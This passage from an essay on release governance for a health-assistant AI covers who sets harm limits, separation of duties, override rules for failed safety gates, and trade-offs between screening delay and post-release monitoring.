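The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could be reasonable for a maker that labels hundreds of conversations a day, but it would be a bad idea for one with no surveillance plan, so approval on these terms should require such a plan.

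### Who decides

The people accountable for harm should set the limit before any results exist. For the health assistant, this could be a head of clinical safety who consults doctors and patients. The product team can explain how many fewer questions the assistant would resolve under a stricter limit, but it shouldn't make the final decision.

Zhou recommends dividing the work among developers, an independent validation group and experts in the field, and deciding beforehand which results block a release. Lonkar separates proposing a change, measuring it and deciding which risks are acceptable, and wants the logs to record these roles separately even when software performs some of them.

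The separation is necessary because borderline cases leave room for judgement. C4 failed its screening with 12 seriously misleading replies in 1,000, and would have passed with 9 under the Bonferroni cut-off. Someone whose bonus depends on resolved questions could get it through by deciding that three of the 12 replies were unclear rather than misleading, and might sincerely believe it. OpenAI gave good user ratings more weight than its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, which shows how persuasive evidence of usefulness can be, even without any dishonesty.

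Safety reviewers can be biased too. If they take the blame for every harmful release but never for blocking a useful update, they will tend to block too much. The product team should be able to appeal, and the reviewers' record should include the good updates they delayed.

Overriding a failed gate is sometimes right. For example, if C2 turns out to have a 5% harm rate and C0 is no longer available, a replacement at 2.5% would halve the harm even though it fails the limit. The override should come from a named senior person outside the product team, who writes down the reason, limits the traffic where possible and sets an end date. Nobody should be able to override the cap on grave harm just because a candidate is more useful. If every available configuration exceeds that cap, the team should consider switching the assistant off.

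### The cost of delay

The main objection to this testing is that it delays improvements for users. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools. The objection is strongest when an update corrects a harm. If an update would cut the harm rate from 1.6% to 0.8%, delaying it for two weeks would mean about 2,240 more people are misled.

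Qin and colleagues' results give the objection some support. In another of their experiments, the checks caught every faulty upgrade but seem to have rejected more than half of the good ones. They call this figure a false-accept rate, but they explain it by saying that stricter settings reject more candidates, which only makes sense for false rejections.

Most of the delay, however, comes from the canary rather than the gate. In this example, if offline screening delays a correction by one day, about 160 users are misled in the meantime. An unscreened update that backfired and raised the harm rate to 4% would mislead 480 extra people a day until the team noticed. With 20 labels a day, noticing would take 15 days, so a day of screening is worthwhile if more than about 2% of such corrections would backfire. With 200 labels a day, that threshold rises to about 18%. Good monitoring can therefore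 justify a faster release, though this calculation leaves out grave harms that are too rare for monitoring to catch quickly.

An operator can prepare a faster route for corrections. The team can return to a configuration with a valid certificate without a new test, or switch off a tool if it has already certified the assistant without that tool. If a new fix is needed, the team can screen it in a day, start its canary at a larger share of traffic and finish the remaining tests while the canary runs. Updates that only make the assistant more useful can wait for the full procedure, since C2 is already serving everyone within the limit.
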